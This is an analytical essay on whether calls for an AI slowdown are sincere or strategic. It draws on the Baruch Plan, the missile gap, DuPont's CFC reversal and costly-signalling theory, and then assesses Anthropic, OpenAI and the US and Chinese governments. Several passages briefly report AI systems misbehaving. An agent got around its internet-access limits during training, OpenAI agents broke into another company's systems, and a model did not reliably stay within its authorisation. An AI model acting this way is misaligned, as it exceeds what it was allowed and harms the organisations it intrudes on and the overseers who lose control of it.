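Historians disagree about how sincere the Americans were, partly because the Americans disagreed among themselves. Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and the others who wrote the original report believed their scheme could work. Baruch was at best weakly committed to it. He and his advisers thought they had offered as much as the United States safely could, and preferred no agreement to a more generous one. The historian Shane Maddock goes further and calls the plan a propaganda ploy.

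The military advice Baruch received fits the less flattering view. In a letter in the *Department of State Atomic Energy Files*, Admiral William Leahy, Truman's senior military adviser, told him to accept no limit on bomb production until inspection had proved effective and the peace treaties with the defeated countries had come into force. Leahy thought the bomb would be useful in negotiating those treaties. Truman told Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm.

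This caution had a defensible reason. According to a history of the period by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, the United States was bringing its soldiers home and officials feared the Soviet army in Europe, so they refused to give up the bomb without reliable controls. A government can sincerely want an agreement and still insist on terms that its rival won't accept.

Soviet documents later showed that Moscow was no more sincere. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification. In cables described in David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, Molotov then told Stalin that the Americans were attacking this weakness and suggested adding inspection bodies under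 the Security Council. Stalin agreed within two days. Holloway thinks Stalin wanted to deny the Americans any political benefit from their monopoly while offering a coherent alternative. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb.

At the end of December the Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Truman called the vote "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". That was a generous reading, since the Soviet Union had the most to lose, had abstained, and could block the plan in the Security Council. The plan had failed by early 1947.

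The Soviet reading of the American terms was largely right, and the danger was also real. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. Better terms might not have prevented this buildup. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection thorough enough for Washington would have seemed safe to Stalin, who refused to have foreign inspectors in his country.

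American officials also misjudged how long their lead would last. In 1944 two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, said that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, usually said twenty. His confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and the secrecy made it hard for anyone to challenge him. Anyone who believed him had little reason to hurry or to offer better terms. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

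### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The next month a committee of outside experts under Rowan Gaither warned President Eisenhower in a secret report, soon leaked to the press, that the Soviet Union could have a dangerous missile force by 1959. American intelligence agencies then produced forecasts of how many intercontinental missiles it would have:

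| Date of US estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 10 in 1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or three years after the first 10 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |

Satellite photographs led to the last drop in American estimates of the Soviet missile force. In August 1960 the Air Force recovered the first film from a Corona spy satellite, and over the following year analysts searched the Soviet Union for launch sites and found very few. Historians now think the Soviet Union had about four operational launch pads for intercontinental missiles in 1961, near the northern town of Plesetsk. The rocket that launched Sputnik was huge and took many hours to prepare for firing, so Soviet planners built only a few and waited for a better one. The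 United States was already ahead, with dozens of missiles that could reach the Soviet Union and hundreds of long-range bombers.

Many people had gained from the mistaken belief in a missile gap. The Air Force wanted money for missiles and bombers. Convair built the Atlas missile, and one of its executives, Thomas Lanphier, gave alarming figures to Senator Stuart Symington, his former boss and a former Air Force secretary. John F. Kennedy attacked the Republicans over the gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. Nikita Khrushchev gained too, because he wanted the West to fear a force he did not have. In 1959 he boasted that a single Soviet factory had produced 250 missiles in a year.

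Analysts were also honestly uncertain about much of this. They knew roughly what Soviet factories could build but had little evidence of what the factories were actually building. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and their flights over it ended when one was shot down in May 1960. An analyst who had found no missile bases could not tell whether there were none or the planes had missed them. The Soviet atomic bomb had also surprised the agencies in 1949, which gave them good reason to distrust low estimates. William Burr's article in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994) opens with the remark that the history of Soviet strategic weapons is also "a history of U.S. perceptions".

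Honest uncertainty does not fully explain why the armed services disagreed, since they saw much the same evidence. The Air Force tended to give the highest numbers, while by 1961 Army and Navy intelligence thought the Soviet Union had only a few missiles. A small Soviet force suited the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, but they were right. A sceptic who dismissed every estimate that helped the budget of the service making it would have rejected the most accurate estimate as well as the least accurate.

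Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed but could not publish his best evidence without admitting to the U-2 flights. CIA director Allen Dulles briefed Kennedy during the campaign, and historians dispute whether the briefings gave Kennedy good reason to stop alleging a gap. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that the Soviet Union had no lead in missiles, and the White House promptly disowned the remark. By October the administration was publicly declaring American superiority.

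Kennedy still went ahead with a large missile programme. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although the fear that had helped justify the expansion had turned out to be mistaken. Threat inflation can therefore do lasting harm even when most people involved believe the threat and the government corrects the facts within a few years.

### DuPont and the ozone layer, 1974 to 1988

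In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning about CFCs in the journal Nature. These gases are so stable that they drift unchanged into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields life from most of that light. The chlorine atom survives the reaction, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The warning was a prediction from laboratory chemistry, and nobody had yet measured any ozone loss caused by CFCs.

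DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It called the theory that they damage the ozone layer unproven and opposed regulation, but in 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. DuPont had begun looking for substitutes but cut back the research around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely and customers had no reason to pay more for a replacement.

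The evidence became much stronger in 1985, when Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1970s. Scientists still disputed the cause, and some suspected changes in the winds. In September 1986 an American industry group and then DuPont said they would support international limits on CFCs. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s.

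DuPont had good commercial reasons to change sides. CFCs had become a cheap commodity that many companies could make, while the substitutes were likely to sell for several times as much and only a few large chemical companies could develop them. DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market. Environmentalists had also sued the US government to force a decision, so DuPont faced possible limits in the United States alone, whereas a treaty would bind its foreign competitors too. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe give this explanation in *There's Money in the Air*, a 1997 article on DuPont's strategy.

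DuPont had no finished substitute for the main refrigerant in 1986. Its British rival ICI opened a commercial plant for one in 1990, about as early as DuPont did, so it is hard to argue that DuPont supported the treaty because it had already beaten its rivals to a substitute. CFCs also brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, so a wrong decision either way would have cost the company little.

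The events of March 1988 are the best evidence of why DuPont decided to stop making CFCs. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a NASA-led panel of more than a hundred scientists reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Profit probably made the decision easier, but DuPont's commercial prospects had hardly changed in those twenty days, so the new science explains the timing.

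### Why the Europeans signed

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in his book *Ozone Diplomacy* that many Europeans thought Washington was using an ozone scare to help American industry. Some believed that American companies had secretly developed substitutes. European companies exported a large share of their CFCs and stood to lose markets. Americans suspected the European Community of defending those exports.

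Each side's early proposals encouraged the suspicion because, as in 1946, each government thought the fairest rule was the one that burdened it least. Before 1985, the United States and its allies proposed a worldwide ban on CFCs in spray cans, which most of them had already adopted. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity, which it already had, and its factories had enough spare capacity to increase output under such a cap.

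The Montreal Protocol overcame this by limiting both production and consumption. American companies had to make the same percentage cuts as European ones, and anyone could compete to sell substitutes. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country that refused to sign would lose customers. The European Community could meet its consumption limit as a bloc, which gave its members some flexibility. West Germany wanted strong cuts, and members of the US Congress were threatening trade restrictions against countries that did nothing. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the Community signed. The treaty provided for regular scientific reviews and allowed its members to change the limits, so they could sign without trusting DuPont or agreeing on what had caused the ozone hole.

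Evidence came almost at once, in August and September 1987, when research aircraft flying into the Antarctic hole found that ozone fell sharply where a reactive form of chlorine rose. Governments later replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out, every UN member joined the treaty, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The remedy also suited DuPont, which sold substitutes, as one would expect from Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, a problem the original warning had not covered, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well.

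### How far the comparison with AI goes

In these three cases, a reader could not have predicted from the speaker's interests whether a warning would turn out to be true. The cases were chosen for their differences, so they can't show how often self-interested warnings are true. Satellites settled the argument about Soviet missiles, and instruments on the ground and in aircraft settled the one about ozone. No measurement could have settled the argument over the Baruch Plan, because the two governments agreed about what the bomb could do but distrusted each other's intentions.

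Amodei's plan resembles Baruch's in its order. The United States would secure its advantage first and then ask its rival for a joint slowdown, so Beijing has the same grounds for complaint that Moscow had. The DuPont case shows that a suspicious government may still sign an agreement that limits both sides, but the Europeans were allies of the United States, and CFCs had little military value.

Private companies are also much more important in AI than they were in atomic energy. In 1946 the American government owned the bombs and the factories, so Baruch could offer to give them up. Amodei cannot offer Beijing anything on Washington's behalf. His position is closer to DuPont's, except that DuPont could lose CFCs with little effect on its business, while Anthropic depends on its frontier models.

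The danger from AI is also more disputed than the danger from atomic weapons was in 1946, when everyone at the UN knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the accident risks of AI as "more subtle, theory dependent, or fantastic seeming". AI is more comparable to CFCs in the decade after 1974, when scientists had a plausible mechanism for ozone loss but had not measured any damage. The attack on Hugging Face does not show how likely a catastrophe is, and there is no agreed way to measure that. Waiting for one carries a different risk than it did with CFCs, because ozone loss was gradual enough for governments to act after they had seen it, whereas Amodei fears a disaster within months.

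Verification is also harder for AI. Satellites can photograph missile bases, and scientists can measure CFCs in the air wherever they were made. Satellites can photograph data centres too, but the images don't show whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or recommending videos. Baruch could make inspection easier by treating any private bomb-fuel plant as a violation, but this approach would not help much with AI chips because thousands of companies have lawful uses for them. As with uranium, governments can try to track the best chips, since few companies can make them.

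Zaidi and Dafoe point out another difference that makes an AI agreement harder for the country in second place. A nuclear power gains little from more bombs once it can retaliate after any attack, so it can safely accept a smaller arsenal than its rival's. Nobody has identified a similar level of AI capability at which a country could safely stop.

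## How to tell concern from the pursuit of advantage

A chief executive who fears AI and one who only wants to hold back competitors could give the same speech. An observer can learn more from their actions, especially sacrifices that only the frightened one would think worthwhile. AI companies made several sacrifices in 2025 and 2026, but they also did things that suggest they were pursuing an advantage.

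### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for political leaders to make a claim about foreign policy believable. Leaders tie their hands when they make a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking, so they lose nothing if they keep it. They sink costs when they spend money up front, for instance by mobilising troops, and that money is gone whatever happens next. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands.

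*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021) also discusses costs that fall due later and costs that the sender can partly recover. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). A company ties its hands by publicly promising to test its models, and sinks costs by building testing facilities. It takes on later costs by agreeing to lasting outside verification. It may recover some of the cost of investing in models whose workings people can inspect.

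A large sacrifice makes a signal informative only if an insincere speaker would be less willing than a sincere one to make it. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) applied this idea to rivals who distrust each other. He found that trustworthy rivals can reassure each other if they will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones would.

Suppose a government is considering a concession and sees an even chance that its rival will respond in kind. If the rival does, the cooperation is worth 10 to a sincere government and 4 to an insincere one. If the rival does not, either type of government suffers the same loss. When that loss is 6, a sincere government expects to gain 2 on balance and an insincere one expects to lose 1, so only a sincere government would concede. Both would concede if the loss were 3, and neither would if it were 12. The concession is evidence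 of sincerity only if the loss is between 4 and 10. Yoder and Haynes (2021), in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted.

The method fails if deception is valuable enough. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a country that expects AI to give it overwhelming power over its rivals. An aggressive country in that position has even more reason than a peaceful one to look harmless until it gains that power. In the example above, an insincere government might value its rival's trust at 20 because it plans to exploit that trust. It would then make concessions that a sincere government would find too risky.

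Public statements still carry some information. Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, argue that states can reassure each other just by consistently claiming to be cooperative, because a hostile state loses something by hiding its real policy. Something similar may happen inside AI companies. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. If the company stopped caring about safety, those employees would probably notice, and some might resign or talk to journalists.

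### A worked example

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a company head is sincere or strategic. A sincere head would want a slowdown even if it brought the company no advantage, while a strategic one wants only the advantage. Suppose also that a sincere head issues a public warning with probability 0.9 and takes a costly step with probability 0.5. For a strategic head, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1. Assume that, for either type, issuing the warning doesn't change the probability of the costly step.

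If the observer starts out undecided, they can picture 200 speakers, 100 sincere and 100 strategic. Of the sincere speakers, 90 issue the warning and 45 of those also take the costly step. Of the strategic speakers, 70 issue the warning and 7 of those also take the step. So 90 of the 160 speakers who warn are sincere (56 per cent), as are 45 of the 52 who also take the step (87 per cent).

The table gives the same calculation for a suspicious observer, who initially thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the speaker is sincere. It also includes two other cases.

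| What the observer has seen | Belief in sincerity, starting from 50% | Belief in sincerity, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A warning | 56% | 12.5% |
| A warning, but no costly step when one was possible | 42% | 7% |
| A warning and a costly step | 87% | 42% |
| A warning and two separate costly steps | 97% | 78% |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured these probabilities for AI executives. In this example, the warning is weak evidence of sincerity because a strategic speaker would issue it nearly as often as a sincere one. Giving something up is stronger evidence because a sincere speaker is five times as likely to do it. An undecided observer should therefore be more doubtful than before if a speaker warns of disaster and then gives up nothing.

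### Why two governments can disagree

Suppose the undecided observer and the suspicious one are two governments. After the warning and the costly step, the undecided one is fairly sure that the speaker is sincere, while the suspicious one still thinks it slightly more likely that the speaker is after an advantage. Both have reasoned correctly from the same acts, yet the gap between their estimates of the probability that the speaker is sincere has grown from 40 percentage points to 45. A second costly step would narrow it to 19 points, so a speaker who faces a suspicious audience needs to take several such steps.

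Governments can also disagree about what a strategic speaker would do. If the suspicious government thinks such a speaker would take the step as often as a sincere one, perhaps because a reputation for safety attracts customers, its belief stays at 12.5 per cent however much the speaker gave up to take it.

People may not reason this carefully. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Costly signals drove opinions further apart, because the people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least. Officials in Beijing or Washington may be more careful than survey respondents, but they also have more reason to stick to a position they have announced in public.

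The two governments are asking about different actors. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the capabilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. Officials who think this way want to know what Washington will do with a lead, and learning that Amodei is sincere would only partly tell them. Patell and Guest also point out that a state's intentions can change when its leaders change their minds or leave office. The same is true of companies, so good evidence about a chief executive in 2026 could be out of date by 2028.

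Mixed motives are a bigger problem for the worked example, because it divides speakers into the sincere and the strategic, and a person can be both. Amodei could fear a catastrophe, distrust the Chinese Communist Party and want Anthropic to make money at the same time. With such a person, it is more useful to ask how much advantage they will give up when their motives conflict, and to look for occasions when that happened.

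### Five indicators

Signalling theory suggests five questions to ask about someone who calls for restraint:

1. Have they paid a price that a strategic speaker would have avoided?
2. Would the burden they propose fall on them as heavily as on their rivals?
3. Can outsiders check what they say they have done?
4. Have they kept to the same position over time?
5. Did they hold the position when it was against their interest?

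These questions are for assessing speakers, unlike the four checks on trade measures, which were for assessing policies. None of them is conclusive on its own. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) also warns that a signal's meaning depends on its context, so two audiences can interpret the same act differently.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic has done best on outside verification. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had begun giving METR employee-like access, a month after Amodei promised it. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

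Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the terms on which Anthropic gave METR employee access. Anthropic's employees may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

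These terms are an improvement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an earlier arrangement that let Anthropic veto the review, although Anthropic removed nothing. Announcing the new terms also makes it harder for Anthropic to return to the old ones, because doing so would look bad.

METR published two further reviews on 5 November, from a separate project that began before the embedded arrangement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, a finding that a company seeking only approval would not have welcomed.

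The other review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reasons are plausible, but they would also suit a company with something to hide. Anthropic is less likely to be hiding something because METR saw the evidence before it was removed.

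Others doubt that the team is large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who follow procedures developed over decades. Krell still preferred six evaluators to none, and suggested watching whether the number grows as the models improve.

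### Anthropic's delay and its faster progress

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the start moved from November to January. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

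The six-week delay does well on the tests of cost and symmetry. It costs Anthropic revenue, because the company earns most of its money from recent models and six weeks is about a third of the four months by which Epoch estimates that open models trail closed ones. Unlike the chip controls that Amodei wants, the delay burdens his own company and does not restrict China.

It does less well on verification, because the company itself reports the length of the delay and the reasons for it. A company can postpone a training run because its chips are late or its code isn't ready, and then give safety as the reason. METR's embedded team is in a good position to find out whether that happened.

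The delay may also have benefited Anthropic, because better security protects the public but also protects the company's most valuable property from theft. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, studied a similar problem with mobilising troops, which costs money but also improves a country's chances in a war. He found that this combination makes bluffing possible.

The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants to make compulsory. He said the wait could grow over time. The difference fits his argument that no company can slow down much on its own, but it would also fit a company that prefers gestures that require little sacrifice.

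Anthropic has meanwhile been speeding up. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be from about 1.3 to 3 times. A company moving at double speed could stop all work for six weeks and still make 92 weeks' worth of progress in a year, measured at its old pace. Amodei could therefore truthfully say that Anthropic had delayed its next model even if the company was developing AI faster than ever.

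### Customers turned away and a pledge withdrawn

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by Chinese firms, even if they operated outside China. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That figure is self-reported. If the loss was $200 million, it was about 4 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which is a lot to give up for a purely symbolic act.

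Anthropic gave up revenue when it turned away Chinese-owned customers, but it didn't do so to slow AI development. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic distrusts the Chinese government, but not that it fears losing control of its own models. The decision also made distillation harder, so Anthropic may have recovered part of the lost revenue by protecting its lead. An American official sees a sacrifice for national security, while a Chinese official sees an American company joining the campaign against China.

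The strongest evidence against Anthropic is that it withdrew its 2023 commitment to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer have to pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

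Anthropic's 2023 pledge was what Fearon calls tying hands. Such a promise is believable only if breaking it would harm the company. When Anthropic went back on the pledge, it received bad publicity, but its revenue kept growing extraordinarily fast and investors later competed for its shares. Observers should therefore give its later promises less weight than they gave the 2023 pledge.

Anthropic can reasonably say in its defence that if one company stops while its rivals continue, the world may get the same dangerous model a few months later from someone less careful. The company took this position again in June, saying it would pause only if its competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same, according to the software firm NineTwoThree. Amodei's rule that democracies should slow down only by as much as they lead applies the same reasoning to countries. So Anthropic has been fairly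 consistent since February, though not since 2023. But a company that never intended to pause could adopt this position just as easily, since it can always point to a rival that hasn't stopped.

In his November essay, Amodei added that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Outsiders could not tell when the company had come to believe that, so the promise constrains it very little.

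Anthropic rewrote its safety pledge around the time it was refusing the Pentagon some military uses of its models. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reports that OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks hours after the Defense Department cut its use of Claude. A single score for Anthropic's sincerity would hide that its leaders were evidently prepared to lose business to a competitor over one principle while loosening another.

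Amodei's record on the last indicator, whether he held a position against his interest, differs between his belief in the danger and his call for a slowdown. He was working on the risks of AI by 2016, long before Anthropic existed, so that belief came before his present interests. But he rejected a slowdown in 2023, when Anthropic was a small company trying to catch up with OpenAI, and called for one in 2026, when Anthropic was one of the leaders and had most to gain from everyone keeping their positions. His explanation, that the models of 2023 were too weak to learn from, may well be right. A better test would be whether he still wanted everyone to slow down if Anthropic fell behind.

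### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has given up more than Anthropic in some respects. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it stopped training its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

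These steps were expensive for a company in a close race, and they burdened nobody else. But a strategic company would also have had reason to take them, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems and OpenAI faced lawsuits, investigations and the risk of another break-in. A chemical company that shuts a plant after an explosion shows that it is not reckless, but not that it puts safety before profit. If a sincere company would have paused with probability 0.9 and a strategic one with probability 0.6, the pause would raise an undecided observer's estimate that the company is sincere only from 50 to 60 per cent.

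Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence of concern, since OpenAI acted on internal tests of a model it had not yet released. But customers don't want an agent that ignores its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back. The pauses are also self-reported. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, but its report came out two days before OpenAI restarted its largest run, so it can't confirm what OpenAI did in September.

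Some restraint may not have been the company's own choice. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that OpenAI reportedly limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models that summer because the US government asked it to. An observer who counted this as a voluntary sacrifice would misjudge OpenAI.

### What the companies do about binding laws

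Support for a strict law ought to be one of the best signs of real concern. A company can't withdraw a law the way Anthropic withdrew its own promise. A law also binds competitors, so a company that sincerely wants to slow down has more reason to want one than to stop alone.

The companies' positions have changed a good deal. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models. Anthropic asked legislators to remove most of the state's power to act before harm had occurred. After legislators weakened the bill, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder law that mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report incidents. That year OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws.

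By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both calling for much stricter rules. OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. Amodei proposed an agency with the power to stop a training run, although Anthropic had asked California to leave out a similar power two years earlier. The Hugging Face attack and faster progress could explain the change. But Parekh observes that OpenAI's plan of 30 November named no enforcer, so Amodei's plan of the same day would restrict his own company much more.

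Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, thinks Anthropic's lobbying contradicts Amodei's essays. According to Common Dreams, he said the company had used its influence to support "exactly one federal bill", an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block only models that posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Bullock thinks Anthropic's official explanation is that the bill was a mistake, and he does not find this plausible.

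Bullock's count can't include bills about China, because Amodei has backed three on AI chips and exports. If Bullock is otherwise right, Anthropic's leaders endorsed several bills by name that would burden China, while the one bill they supported that would have regulated Anthropic was weak. This is one critic's account, and it leaves out the company's endorsement of SB 53 and its opposition in 2025 to the ten-year ban on state laws. But it covers the weeks between Amodei's two essays, when he was already calling for a slowdown.

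Bullock also proposed a test in which someone writes the federal bill that Amodei describes and Anthropic then says publicly whether it supports the bill. Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities. But Trump would probably veto the bill, so Anthropic could support it with little risk of having to obey it. State bills would be a better test because some are likely to pass.

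Even if a company sincerely supports the law, the law may not work. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear that case-by-case approval would certify companies' models as safe while the danger continued.

### Governments under the same indicators

The US government's statements are inconsistent. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of safety testing before release. According to Chatham House, the White House had reportedly considered 90 days but cut the period after lobbying. Three days after the order, a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Within a week, the government had asked companies to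 be careful and moved to punish them for setting their own limits. In September, Trump called the danger from AI a hoax and then signed an accord about it.

Washington says that losing to China would be a disaster, but an administration that fully believed this would have been reluctant to sell China advanced chips for a share of the revenue. The United States has also been ahead throughout, so its officials have never had to make the claim when it went against their country's interests. The claim would be more convincing if they had argued against slowing down when a slowdown would have helped the United States catch up.

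Beijing does better on consistency, as Chinese officials have warned about AI in similar terms since 2023. The security assessments it requires at home also burden Chinese developers. But they help the Party control what people read, so they are clearer evidence of concern for political stability than of fear of runaway AI. In its reported conditions for talks with Washington, Beijing wanted proof that American companies are audited but did not offer to let outsiders into Chinese laboratories.

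Beijing and Washington each treat restrictions as legitimate when they protect their own lead. Beijing condemns American controls on chips, where China is behind, but has imposed its own on rare earths, where it is ahead. Washington restricts chip exports and condemns China's controls on rare earths.

Either government could send a more convincing signal. Beijing could let foreign evaluators examine a leading Chinese model before release. Washington could require American companies to use part of their lead for safety work, whether or not China agreed to anything. Patell and Guest suggest other ways the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Developers could write respect for national sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. More ambitiously, the US government could place assets in escrow and forfeit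 them if it broke its word.

Patell and Guest do not think any single step would be enough. A country that expected AI to make it vastly richer might not care about losing assets that seem enormous today. An escrow large enough to restrain such a country might also be too large for its politicians to accept.

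## Whether distrust stopped governments from cooperating

The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to warn each other of accidents, even as Beijing was calling a slowdown a form of containment and Washington was calling it a gift to China. There is no public sign that they negotiated over a slowdown.

Earlier talks had gone badly. In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI risks. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and they held no second round while Joe Biden was in office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping did agree that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country is known to have planned otherwise, so they gave up very little by agreeing, and the agreement included no way to check compliance.

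Trump and Xi revived the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that the two leading AI powers need to work together on governing the technology. The meeting took place four months before Amodei's first essay, so the talks were not a response to it.

### The September summit

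Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, less than two weeks after the essay appeared. By then Chinese and American officials had already held a first AI dialogue as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue apparently took place at the New York meetings described in Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, where economic officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats. China's Commerce Ministry announced the dialogue on 24 September. It had threatened countermeasures on 9 September over the American accusations about distillation.

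Before the summit, Trump ruled out a slowdown. He wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also" (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). Only Trump's word supports the claim about China. Xi said in Washington that AI must always remain under human control, which a government could say whether or not it wanted to slow down.

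The two governments published separate accounts of their agreement. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Foreign Ministry, lists AI seventh, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas. It announces a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, which would next meet in November 2026. The White House text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is almost the same, but in it the next exchange is due "by" November and the talks are called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue".

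The White House also claimed that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term instead of "artificial intelligence". Beijing replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and its own text kept the usual term. Four days after the summit ended, Trump ordered the name change at home (The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026)). The disagreement did no harm, because each government could use its own name for the same talks. They could not have left the meaning of a capability limit open, because each would have ended up obeying a different limit.

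The two countries' armed forces also agreed to finalize a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, but says analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

### The November exchange

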